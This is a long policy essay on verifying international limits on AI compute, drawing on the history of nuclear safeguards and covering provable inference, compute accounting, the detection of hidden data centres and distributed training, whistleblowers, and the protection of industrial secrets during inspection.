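Cryptography could eventually replace the trusted cluster. In a zero-knowledge proof, the operator publishes a commitment to its model and proves that this model produced a given answer, without revealing the weights. The inspectors check the proof on an ordinary computer. They don't need to trust the operator's chips, because a false proof would almost certainly fail the check.

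The difficulty is that the proofs take a lot of computation to produce. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* reported that these methods were thousands of times slower than ordinary inference. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* announced FlashProve, a much faster prototype that the company built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare.

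*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a test on Llama 4 Maverick, an openly available model with 400 billion parameters. The model uses only about 17 billion of these for each token, or piece of text, and the work of proving depends on the smaller number. One H100 can prove about 110 tokens a second. The operator first spends about 39 minutes committing to the weights, and this commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is 18.78 megabytes and takes 17 to 21 seconds to check.

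Proving a reply took about 72 times as much chip time as producing it normally, and about 94 times at the heaviest load. An operator couldn't afford to prove every reply, but sampling makes the overhead much less important. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding a false reply if one in a hundred is false, inspectors need 299 proofs. At 1,024 tokens each,

299 × 1,024 ÷ 110 ≈ 2,800 seconds

or about 46 minutes on a single H100. Checking for one false reply in a thousand would take about ten times as long, which is still less than a day.

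These are good numbers for a prototype, but a real service would be more demanding. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, notes that the prototype handles at most 1,024 tokens per request, whereas a reasoning model can write many thousands before it answers. The team checked the mathematics with Lean, a computer proof assistant, but Pogorelec reports that the paper, the Lean version and the running code might not match exactly. Someone still has to compare them by hand.

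Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify rules on the pace of AI development, for instance by confirming that hardware is serving inference. However, a proof can show only that a permitted model wrote a particular reply, not that the chips did nothing else that hour. Inspectors would still need the compute account to check whether the declared replies explain all the chip-hours, and a tap to ensure the sample came from everything the site sent out.

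FlashProve also doesn't prove training. Most earlier proof systems were limited to inference as well, or to light fine-tuning, in which a developer adjusts a small part of a finished model. If proving training had the same 72-fold overhead, a proof of the whole example run would need 7.2 million H100s for 90 days, more than a third of the world's stock of frontier chips. Proving 299 of the 10,000 segments would take about twice as much compute as the run itself. If the run were divided into a million segments of about 8 seconds each, proving 299 of them would add only 2 per cent to its compute. That might be practical, but nobody has demonstrated it for a large training run.

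### Stopping training or limiting it

Because inference is much easier to check, some researchers want to concentrate on it. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes two approaches. Inference-only verification would establish that monitored chips run only permitted models, and could support a coordinated global pause on training. Training verification would check that training stays within agreed limits, such as a maximum number of FLOP. It is technically harder but would let some training continue. Lui reports that a plan called AI 2040 recommends starting with inference only and adding verified training later.

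The technical case for this order is strong. Under an inference-only rule, the parties can keep a list of hashes of permitted models, and every sampled reply has to come from a model on the list. The models don't change, each reply is a small, separate computation, and the boundary can go around a few hundred chips. Inspectors never have to see training data or code. They also don't need to decide whether a run is too large, since any sign of training is a breach. The power patterns in the previous section would also suit this rule better, because they can show that training is happening but not how large the run is.

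Lui doesn't dispute that this work is useful, but warns against putting all or most technical and political effort into it. The main political difficulty is that the parties would have to give up much more under a halt than under a limit. Dean and Larsen give an illustrative breakdown of compute use at a company that is not slowing down, with 64 per cent going to research to make models more capable and 19 per cent to serving customers. Some of that research is inference, but a ban on training would stop much of the rest. It would also stop training for safety research, unless the parties made exceptions they could not check.

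If states will accept limits on training but not a halt, tools that can only verify a halt won't help them reach an agreement. If they do agree to a halt, those tools will give them no verified way to resume training gradually. Both are reasons to develop training verification now, even if inference-only verification is ready first.

Inference also overlaps with training. Much of the computing in reinforcement learning is inference, and distillation trains one model on another's outputs. A site could therefore pass every inference-only check while producing training material for chips that nobody monitors. Dean and Larsen's log records whether outputs feed into training for this reason, though an inspecting body would find it hard to confirm a "no" from the log alone. This weakness matters less if the parties are confident that there are no large undeclared clusters to use the material.

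For a first agreement, it makes more sense to use inference-only verification at sites that declare only inference, and to confine training to a few sites where inspectors can set up the more demanding checks. A complete pause would need only the inference-only sites.

### Whether totals are enough

Adding up chip-hours is simpler than any of these methods. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount of compute, and its division between training and inference, as verifiable now or in the near future. If those totals were enough, the parties could avoid most of the reruns.

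Cankaya expects that a model's total FLOP, or the share of compute that goes to training, will give little information about whether a developer is obeying most of the rules that states might want. A total can't show what data went into a model, what customers use it for, or whether its reasoning stays readable. Cankaya therefore wants evidence about individual jobs, including their input and output text.

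A company can publish a correct figure for the share of its compute spent on capabilities research and still carry out a training run that the figure is meant to prevent. Dean and Larsen give an example in which a company that has slowed down spends 20 per cent of its compute on this research. At the example site, 20 per cent of 90 days' work is 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The company could use all of it for a single run 60 times larger than the draft treaty allows.

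Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that verified totals are necessary for nearly every restriction short of switching the chips off, including restrictions that don't mention compute. A developer can use chips that nobody effectively monitors to try to do whatever the rule prohibits.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests a rule that an auditor would need both a total of chip-hours and a sample of internal requests to check. A developer would file the hash of each new checkpoint with the auditor, and for a fixed number of days it could use that checkpoint only for safety testing. The waiting period might start at 10 days and later rise to 90. Rerunning the sampled requests shows which checkpoint produced each reply, so the auditor can detect early use that a total wouldn't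 reveal. But the sample covers only logged requests, and the auditor needs the total to know how many chip-hours the log left out.

Lifland's reply only partly answers Cankaya's objection that totals are insufficient, because it shows only that they are needed. Lifland's proposal does go further than a total, since it would divide compute by purpose and have outside auditors verify the division. The accuracy of that breakdown would then depend on how well the auditors can classify the work.

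Dean and Larsen, whose proposal is a detailed version of Lifland's, acknowledge that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown. As one safeguard, each disclosure would describe about 30 projects that the company had classified as not improving capabilities, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they used. If misclassified projects used 10 per cent of the compute in that category, the sample would have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one. If they used 1 per cent, the chance would be only 26 per cent. Even if the sample included one, a reader would still have to recognise the misclassification from the company's description.

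With further measures, they think auditors could keep the total error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried hard to mislead them. That would be accurate enough to distinguish a company that spends 20 per cent of its compute on capabilities research from one that spends 64 per cent. At the example site, though, 6 per cent of the work is 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so an undeclared run of 10²⁵ FLOP could still fall within that error.

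## Undeclared sites and chips

Meters, chip counts and reruns all start from an operator's declaration. They can show that a declared data centre did only what its operator said, but not whether the operator has a second, undeclared one. Safeguards specialists therefore distinguish between a declaration's correctness (whether its contents are true) and its completeness (whether it contains everything). The fifth premise of the case for transfer, that inspectors would find undeclared stocks, concerns completeness, where nuclear safeguards failed most seriously.

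### Iraq and North Korea

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material. Inspectors regularly checked its declared reactor fuel and found it in order. After the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave the IAEA extensive access throughout the country, and inspectors discovered work on uranium enrichment, reprocessing experiments and a weapon design, none of which appeared in the accounts. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a research centre that inspectors already visited, in buildings they had no routine right to enter.

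The accounts correctly showed that the declared fuel was still there. But according to Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea (2020), *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism*, the agency had no procedures for finding a programme without obvious links to declared plants. It could in principle have demanded a special inspection, but it didn't know where to send the inspectors. The Karlsruhe engineers had set secret factories aside as virtually impossible to find, which left out programmes like Iraq's.

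North Korea's declaration failed in a different way. In 1992 the country told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all in one operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples at the reprocessing plant, and laboratories worked out when the separation had happened. One form of plutonium, plutonium-241, slowly decays into americium. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then works as a clock:

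americium-241 ÷ plutonium-241 = 2^(t ÷ 14.3) − 1

Here t is the number of years since separation, and 14.3 years is the half-life of plutonium-241. The ratio is about 10 per cent after two years and about 16 per cent after three. A single operation should have left a single age, but the samples indicated three operations, in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

This proved the declaration false, but it did not show whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. The IAEA asked to see two apparent nuclear waste sites that American satellite photographs had helped identify, and North Korea refused. In February 1993 the agency formally demanded a special inspection. North Korea refused again, and the agency's board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement. The IAEA had detected the false declaration within a year, but it could not force North Korea to allow the inspection.

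### What the IAEA added to the accounts

The IAEA responded with Programme 93+2, which began in 1993 and aimed to finish in two years, before a major treaty conference. Its first part used powers the agency already had. Inspectors could make more unannounced visits, ask for the designs of new plants earlier, and take environmental samples at declared sites. Analysts would also study everything the agency knew about a state, instead of assessing each plant separately.

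In environmental sampling, an inspector wipes surfaces with a cloth and a laboratory checks the cloth for tiny particles of uranium or plutonium. The mix of isotopes in a particle can show that someone has enriched uranium there, even if the uranium itself is gone. The particles can persist for years, and an operator can never be sure that they have all been removed.

The second part needed new legal authority, which the IAEA's board approved in 1997 as the Model Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it must also report activities that involve no nuclear material, such as making parts for enrichment machines. Inspectors gain "complementary access" to places beyond the strategic points, including any building on a nuclear site. They normally give 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already at the site. They still may not use this access to check every statement in a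 declaration mechanically.

Germany was among the industrial states that approached these negotiations cautiously. It had a large nuclear industry but no nuclear weapons, so its companies would bear much of the extra reporting and access. The wider access also went against the principle it had fought for in 1970. It still signed a protocol in 1998, along with the other members of the European Union, and the protocol took effect in 2004.

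The IAEA kept its accounts when it added the new measures. Carlson and colleagues write that checking the accounts remains fundamentally important for declared material, and that the agency still plans these checks around the significant quantity. The significant quantity does not apply to undeclared work, where even a small amount of material breaks the agreement. If the new measures lead the agency to conclude that a state has no undeclared material, it can carry out fewer routine inspections at the state's declared plants. By 2018 it had reached that conclusion for 42 of the 53 non-nuclear-weapon states that had nuclear facilities and a protocol in force.

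They also made the agency's judgements harder to examine, because others can't recalculate a judgement that a country is hiding nothing the way they can a balance sheet. Under the older rules, the same type of plant received the same inspections in every country. The IAEA now writes a separate plan for each state, based on its view of how that state might obtain material for a bomb. In 2012 several states complained that this could lead to subjective or politically motivated conclusions.

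### How large a data centre could stay hidden

An AI agreement would need its own supplements to flow accounting from the start. Baker and colleagues point out that a cheat will choose the route least likely to be detected, so a system is roughly as good as its weakest check. Improving the meters at declared data centres achieves little if an undeclared one is easy to hide.

They also distinguish hidden clusters inside known data centres from stand-alone ones. The first kind resembles the undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha. To guard against this, IAEA inspectors check a plant's design and visit during construction to make sure it has no hidden rooms or pipes, and AI inspectors could do the same. They would need access to the whole building at least once, even if routine visits covered only a few strategic points.

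*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) groups methods by how much cooperation they need. Satellite imagery needs none, and it works well on large stand-alone data centres mainly because their cooling equipment is visible from above. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes it usually sits on the roof or beside the building. Epoch AI counts cooling units and fans in satellite images to estimate a site's power, and uses free, low-resolution images to track land clearing and construction.

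Images can also correct what companies publish. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares announcements with images of sites in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis, and finds inconsistencies at both. But 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* notes that an image doesn't reveal who uses the chips, and reports that Epoch AI's search can miss sites below 100 megawatts, which may add up to a lot of compute.

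Koopmanschap and Barten examine how these signs become weaker as a site gets smaller. The table gives their descriptions alongside the time a site would need for a training run, assuming each H100 achieves 40 per cent of 10¹⁵ operations per second.

| H100s | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 10²⁵ FLOP | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–130 MW | Very large cooling plant | 7 hours | 3 days | 1 month |
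| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 3 days | 1 month | 9.5 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital or hotel | 1 month | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning | 9.5 months | 8 years | 79 years |

A site with 10,000 H100s stands out because it needs so much cooling for its size. Its chips fit in about 2,000 square metres, and only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. In one test on satellite images, software recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10-megawatt boundary comes from this single analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better.

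These figures also apply only if nobody is trying to hide the site. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could not rule out a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though one near the upper end would be difficult to conceal. Scher and colleagues likewise consider sites above 100,000 hard to hide, and they call secret projects with undeclared chips a significant challenge for their treaty.

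Whether this is good enough again depends on the limit. Under a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, even a site with 1,000 chips is a serious threat, and from the outside it is hard to distinguish from a hotel.

### Electricity and sales records

Electricity companies can see large, steady loads that satellites might miss. Data centres run around the clock, while most commercial buildings use less power at night. Cryptocurrency mines, smelters and chemical plants also have steady loads, and the United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10,000 megawatts. Searching for steady 10-megawatt loads would therefore give inspectors a list of places to check, but it wouldn't show which ones were data centres. A hidden site using 0.1 megawatts would be one of millions of ordinary commercial customers.

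The method also depends on reports from electricity companies, which a cheating state could dictate. The state might even avoid the public grid by generating its own power. Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate up to a few hundred megawatts, enough for 100,000 H100s.

Sales records track chips, so they work whatever the building looks like. Of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to a company that owns them. Another 1.1 million are somewhere in China, and about 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would trace most of these and leave roughly a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

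That limit is far too loose to be reassuring, since a million H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about three days. A site that size would draw around 1,000 megawatts, so physical signs would probably reveal it long before the records did. The records are more useful for small sites. A register that covered all but 10,000 chips would rule out a hidden cluster of more than 10,000, even if satellite images showed no sign of one.

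Inspectors could also know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers roughly 3 million chips, about 15 per cent of the world's total. Epoch AI looked mainly for large sites that it could confirm from public sources, so a chip's absence from the catalogue doesn't mean that it is hidden. But inspectors would have to locate the remaining chips before they could say that the opening declarations were complete.

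### How soon someone might find it

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate the size of site that might escape detection, but not how long it would do so. A simple calculation shows what such an estimate would have to settle. Suppose that a site takes a year to build, and that every month there is the same chance p that someone finds it. After m months,

chance of discovery = 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

With 10,000 chips, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP ends about 21.5 months after construction starts. The chance of finding the site by then is 90 per cent if p is 10 per cent, and 35 per cent if p is 2 per cent. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP ends after 13 months, and the corresponding chances are 75 and 23 per cent.

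Nobody has measured p, and it would change over time. The risk of discovery is probably highest during construction, because building a site produces visible changes and involves many contractors. This helps with sites built after an agreement begins. There is no construction to watch at a site that was already running, which is one reason to settle the opening inventory early.

A discovery also has to come before the run ends to prevent anything. Daley writes that if the inspecting body finds out after somebody has trained and copied the model, it has "information, not a warning". Seizing the chips then won't remove the copies.

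### No dust to wipe up

The most important gap in the tools for verifying AI compute use is the lack of anything like environmental sampling. In North Korea, such sampling showed inspectors in 1992 what a nuclear plant had done in 1989. An inspector who enters an undeclared data centre a month after a training run will find chips, cables and perhaps empty disks. The heat will have gone, and computation leaves no physical residue that a laboratory could analyse.

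The trained model would be the best evidence, but it fits on a few disks, so the operator can move it before inspectors arrive.

A limit on chips instead of their use would make up for part of this, since inspectors would only have to show that undeclared chips existed. Similarly, the IAEA doesn't have to prove that missing nuclear material went into a bomb, because its safeguards agreements also cover diversion "for purposes unknown". The other parties still wouldn't know whether a dangerous model existed, but they would have grounds to act without having to reconstruct a deleted computation.

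Small sites would remain a problem. A site with 17 H100s would clearly breach the draft treaty's limit of 16, but inspectors would have very little chance of finding it.

### Training spread over many sites

A cheat could also split a large training run between sites that are each too small to notice. This used to be impractical because training needs fast connections. With newer methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. Researchers at Google DeepMind have used this approach to train models with billions of parameters with about a hundredth of the bandwidth and similar results.

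The company Prime Intellect used an open version of the method in late 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on computers in three continents. Its chips were busy for 83 to 96 per cent of the time, so distance cost it at most about a sixth of its compute. The model processed about a trillion pieces of text. By the rule of six operations per parameter, the run took

6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² FLOP

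This is only 6 per cent of the limit in the draft treaty, and less than a thousandth of 10²⁶ FLOP. But a small company carried out the run two years ago, so it does not show what a state could do now.

Memory also limits what small sites can train. Training a model with a trillion parameters requires keeping about 12 terabytes of data in memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so 100 of them have only 8 terabytes and can't hold the model. Sites that small would have to train a smaller model or split the large one between them, which takes far more communication. Sites with 1,000 chips have enough memory, so they are probably the more realistic concern for the largest models.

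Dividing a run doesn't necessarily make it safer for the cheat, because finding any one site exposes the project. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over three months takes 30,000 H100s, or 30 sites of 1,000. If each site has a 5 per cent chance of discovery, and these chances are independent, the chance that someone finds at least one is

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79 per cent

If a run is spread over 300 sites of 100 chips, and each site has a 1 per cent chance of being found, the chance of finding at least one is 95 per cent. But a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in the same time needs only three such sites, which lowers the chance to 3 per cent. Both figures assume that the chances are independent, which they may not be, since whatever hides one site well could hide them all.

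Spreading chips across many sites weakens satellites and power monitoring much more than it weakens a chip register, because the number of chips missing from the register is 30,000 whether they are at one site or many. Baker and colleagues make the same point about whistleblowers, since a project with 30 sites needs people at all of them.

### People who know

A secret AI project needs engineers, builders and suppliers, any of whom might reveal it. Baker and colleagues counted the people whom developers publicly credited for well-known models: 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. These lists probably leave out many who built and maintained the data centres.

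If each of 287 people independently has a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting the project in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 76 per cent. With 30 people it is only 14 per cent. A state would choose people it trusted and watch them closely, so the real chances could be much lower. The project may also need fewer people as AI takes over more of the engineering. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI systems could be required to refuse such work and report it, but someone would first have to confirm that the developer had not removed that behaviour.

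They propose several ways to make reporting easier. Employees could confidentially see parts of their employer's declaration, so they would notice if their own data centre was missing. Inspectors could meet employees regularly in person, which would make it harder for the state to silence them. The agreement could also offer anonymity and rewards. These programmes need little new technology, but if no reports came in, inspectors could not reliably tell whether there was nothing to report or people were too afraid to come forward.

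Interviews don't require anyone to come forward. Inspectors can ask several people the same questions and look for contradictions, and the parties can restrict the questions to protect other secrets. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

National intelligence agencies can also look for secret projects without the state's cooperation. Nuclear safeguards rely on such intelligence in practice. Carlson and colleagues write that information from other states has been very important in most, if not all, cases where the IAEA found a breach, and that it can never match a major state's intelligence capabilities. The Institute for Progress's *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* recommends that American agencies develop their own ways to monitor AI compute.

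A state that supplies intelligence may be mistaken or have an interest in the accusation, so Carlson and colleagues want the IAEA to treat such intelligence as questionable until the agency has confirmed it independently. To confirm it, inspectors need the right to visit a suspicious site at short notice. Nuclear inspectors can then take samples there, but AI inspectors would have to arrive while the chips were still in the building.

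### When to stop looking

A search for undeclared sites is open-ended in the way the Karlsruhe engineers complained about, because there is always another building to check. Checking whether a material balance closes gives a definite result.

Daley draws three warnings about how this could go wrong from the history of arms control. The first is that access that shows compliance also reveals things an adversary can use. Missile silos were fairly easy to monitor because they were large, fixed and clearly military, whereas a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A data centre is easy to see, like a silo, but has both civilian and military uses, like a fermenter.

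Daley also warns that better analysis improves both verification and spying. A rival might use a series of harmless-looking compliance reports to work out how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's chips are. It could also keep the data and examine it again later with better AI.

The third is that politicians decide how much doubt is acceptable. A state could in theory muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, and the science did not settle how much of this risk a test ban could tolerate. In the debates over a ban, opponents assumed that muffling would be easy and treated any remaining possibility of it as disqualifying. Supporters stressed how difficult it would be and what would happen to a state that was caught.

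Daley thinks the three problems make each other worse. Fear of spying leads a state to restrict access, restricted access leaves more doubt, and domestic opponents use the doubt to demand more access. Daley infers this from history rather than measurement, but it fits the search for hidden data centres well, since every estimate of what might escape detection gives opponents another number to quote. Daley suggests the parties agree in advance which kinds of cheating the system has to detect, then jointly test whether it can detect them. Scientists preparing for a nuclear test ban spent two decades on such joint work, and Daley thinks AI would need much shorter cycles.

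In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari of Uppsala University analysed 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other in 95 per cent of cases. All ten promises not to interfere with the other side's satellites and other means of monitoring, and all seven bans on concealment, were in two-party treaties. An agreement between the United States and China could include both. A ban on concealment would be particularly useful, because trying to hide a data centre would itself be a breach.

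Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that treaties with more members relied much more on international inspectors, who used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. They also report that states rarely demand a challenge inspection when the suspected violator has a powerful protector. They suggest that unusual compute use should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no state has to make an accusation. This could work well at declared sites, but a hidden data centre has no meter to detect unusual use.

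Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 for how intensively they verify compliance, giving the most weight to the number of mechanisms and the depth of access. Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, with large exceptions such as the Biological Weapons Convention, which scored only 19. The researchers chose the weights, so small differences in score mean little, but the gap between that treaty and the top-scoring nuclear agreements is large.

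Strong verification of any kind is unusual. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly 40 per cent of 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 have no oversight. States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the following decade. The three agreements with the highest scores in the other Uppsala study were START I, New START and the INF Treaty, which were all between Washington and Moscow and are no longer in force.

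## Industrial secrets, equal treatment and rules that need more than counting

Rival states will accept inspections only if they can tolerate what the inspectors learn. The sixth premise of the case for transfer is that counting compute reveals less than open access would and is still enough to verify the agreed rules. The first claim looks fairly sound, but whether counting is enough depends on the rule.

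### What the measurements would tell a rival

A chip register is the least sensitive of the proposed records. Baker and colleagues point out that a list of who owns which chips is much less useful to a competitor than a record of how the owners use them, which would include the models and the developers' methods. An enemy could use a register to choose which data centres to attack, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were despite the same risk. Krawec would also keep hardware lists confidential, as the IAEA does with states' declarations.

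Some of the other measurements are more revealing. The last three rows of the table show what open access would add.

| What inspectors obtain | What a rival could work out from it |
|---|---|
| Number, model and location of chips | How much compute a company has, and where |
| Size and dates of a training run | When to expect a new model, and how much the developer has invested in it |
| Chip-hours used and operations declared | How efficiently the developer's software runs |
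| Slow power readings for a whole site | How busy the site is, and perhaps whether it is training a model |
| Fast power readings for one chip | Possibly some of the data on the chip |
| Hashes of network traffic, with times | When the chips communicate, but not what they send |
| Code | The developer's methods |
| Model weights | The finished model |
| Conversations with staff | Plans, failed experiments and know-how |

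A developer's efficiency is a commercial secret. Anyone who knows how many operations a developer ran and how many chip-hours it used can calculate its utilisation. With those figures, a company that achieves 40 per cent utilisation would learn that a competitor achieving 45 per cent gets an eighth more work out of each chip, though it would not learn how the competitor does it.

Figures can also reveal more together than separately. Take the earlier example of a run of 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. By the rule of six operations per parameter for each piece of text,

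parameters × pieces of text = 3.1 × 10²⁶ ÷ 6 ≈ 5.2 × 10²⁵

The model could have one trillion parameters and be trained on 52 trillion pieces of text, or have two trillion parameters and be trained on 26 trillion pieces. But if the inspectors also know that each checkpoint is 12 terabytes, at 12 bytes per parameter, they can tell that the model has one trillion parameters. So the parties would have to consider the figures together when they decide what to declare.

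The danger from power readings depends on how often the meter takes them. Harack and colleagues report that someone who measures a chip's power a thousand times a second can extract data from it, even if the chip has security features meant to keep that data confidential. They think this is infeasible with aggregated readings, though these still show roughly how much compute a site is using. The site-wide method for detecting training needs only about two readings a second, but monitors on individual chips would need stricter controls.

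Even the most sensitive of these measurements reveals much less than the code or the weights would. The first half of the premise is true for chip counts and slow meters.

### Protecting secrets during a check

Recomputation is riskier than metering because it requires giving the weights, data and code to a machine that the inspectors also have to trust. The main protection is to let very little information out of that machine. Baker and colleagues suggest that a test should ideally report only whether the operator passed, which is a single bit.

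This protects the weights almost completely. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, contains 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, while a round of 299 checks releases at most 299 bits. But a valuable algorithmic idea might fit into a kilobyte, or 8,000 bits. Dishonest inspectors could in principle extract that much in 27 rounds if they designed each test to pass or fail depending on the code's contents. If the machine reported only one result per round, they would need 8,000 rounds.

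The operator could prevent this by reading the tests in advance. That does no harm when a test only checks whether a rerun gives the declared result. But when inspectors want to find out what a model can do, an operator who knows the questions can prepare the model for them. Baker and colleagues suggest software that lets a secret test run the model but not read individual weights.

The two sides can also divide control of the room. The inspecting body supplies the computers and protects them from tampering. The operator controls everything around them. It supervises the people who use the room, checks what they take out of it and blocks radio signals with a metal enclosure. For meters and network taps, both sides would use the same simple, published design. The operator could examine a random sample of the devices and watch the factory make them. Keeping the devices offline and having inspectors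 read them on site prevents leaks and stops the inspecting body from sending them all a command to sabotage the site.

Harack and colleagues would put the trusted machines in a neutral country, in a data centre that both sides have examined. The operator would encrypt its files and send them there, and the data centre would delete them after the test. This could reassure the inspecting body, but the developer would have to send its most valuable files abroad. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that no civilian AI data centre is thought to be secure against a serious attack by a capable state. Cankaya would instead put a closed cluster on the operator's own premises, so the files would not have to leave the site.

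Some of the secrets belong to the operator's customers. Rerunning a sample of inference requires the operator to keep their requests, which may include medical records or classified documents. Storage would add only about 0.01 per cent to the cost of inference, so the obstacle is privacy. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping requests for only a few days, or letting large customers store their own. Small customers could tell the inspectors that their use was permitted, but they might not notice if the operator answered them with a somewhat smaller model and used the saved chip-hours for something else.

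A failed check threatens all these protections. In the process Baker and colleagues describe, the inspecting body first asks for an explanation, then examines the suspicious site more closely, and then lets the tests report more. As a last resort, its staff read the code. The parties need some way to settle doubts, but this process gives a rival a reason to invent them, so an agreement would have to set a high threshold for reading the code.

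### Rules that accounts can verify

Whether counting is enough depends on what the parties have promised. The table sorts some possible rules, most of them from Baker and colleagues, by what inspectors would need to check them.

| Rule | What inspectors need | Are accounts enough? |
|---|---|---|
| A cap on the chips each party owns | A chip register and a search for undeclared chips | Yes |
| A limit on the size of training runs | The same, plus meters, declarations and reruns | Yes, if the limit is large compared with the error |
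| Publishing the compute used to train each large model | The same | Yes, to within the same error |
| Giving other countries access to an agreed model | Reruns of sampled replies | No, but nobody has to judge the model |
| No weapons data in training | A search of the training data | No |
| No release of models with dangerous capabilities | Tests of the model | No |
| Filters that block harmful requests | Samples of requests and replies | No |
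| Good security at the developer | Visits and conversations with staff | No |

The parties can make verification much easier by choosing a rule near the top. A rule that covers only training is also easier to check than one that covers every use of the chips, because if inspectors can establish that certain chips were not used for training, they don't need to know what those chips did instead.

Rules on capabilities require a different kind of inspector. Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe the change as a move from asking whether a substance is present to asking whether a capability is dangerous. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* adds that inspectors must be as capable as the party they inspect when they verify capabilities, but not when they verify physical material. An inspector can weigh plutonium correctly without knowing how to build a bomb, and can count chips without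 understanding the model the chips are training.

Recruiting people who do understand it would be hard. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI developers earn $500,000 to $3 million. The tests would also need constant revision because AI capabilities change substantially every 6 to 24 months, whereas chemical weapons inspection procedures from 1997 still largely work.

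Even a reliable test may measure the wrong thing. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors could prove that a model scores below an agreed level without showing that it is safe, because someone still has to work out which score matters. A compute limit has the same weakness, but the parties can at least agree on its terms.

Inspectors can sometimes test a model without seeing it. The UK's AI Security Institute has worked with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined on a pilot that used security features in chips to run safety tests confidentially. An inspecting body could similarly send its tests to a closed cluster and receive only the results. But Harack and colleagues warn that this may not work for models that use outside tools such as the internet, because they can send information out or bring it in during the test. This is a serious limitation because many AI systems now work as agents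 online.

Governments already obtain direct access to models from developers in their own countries. In June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argued that the result was a licensing system in practice. Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026).

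Access before release lets testers learn what a model does, but it helps little if the developer only uses the model internally. An annual audit could come long after a six-day training run. Compute accounts could help with both problems by showing that a large run had taken place.

Neither arrangement would transfer easily to a rival state. An American company that gives a model to an American agency can go to court if the agency misuses it, but it would have no such protection against Chinese inspectors. The second half of the sixth premise therefore fails for rules on capabilities, which would require closed testing that both parties trusted. It holds for rules on amounts of compute insofar as the accounts are accurate enough.

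### Bookkeepers and outside accountants

Another way to protect secrets is to change who inspects. By the time of the Non-Proliferation Treaty talks, Euratom already had its own inspectors in the six countries of the European Community. West Germany and Italy did not want IAEA inspectors as well, since some might be Soviet citizens. The Soviet Union insisted on IAEA inspection because it did not trust a group of Western allies to inspect themselves.

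George Bunn, who negotiated this part of the treaty for the United States, described how the negotiators broke the deadlock in *Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article* (2006). An American official compared Euratom to a company's bookkeepers and the IAEA to the outside accountants who check their work. Bunn and a colleague then worked out a text with two members of the Soviet delegation. Neither side had permission to change its position, so the Americans reported the draft to Washington as a Soviet one and the Soviets reported it to Moscow as an American one. The final treaty does not mention Euratom, but it allows states to conclude safeguards agreements with the IAEA "either individually or together with other States".

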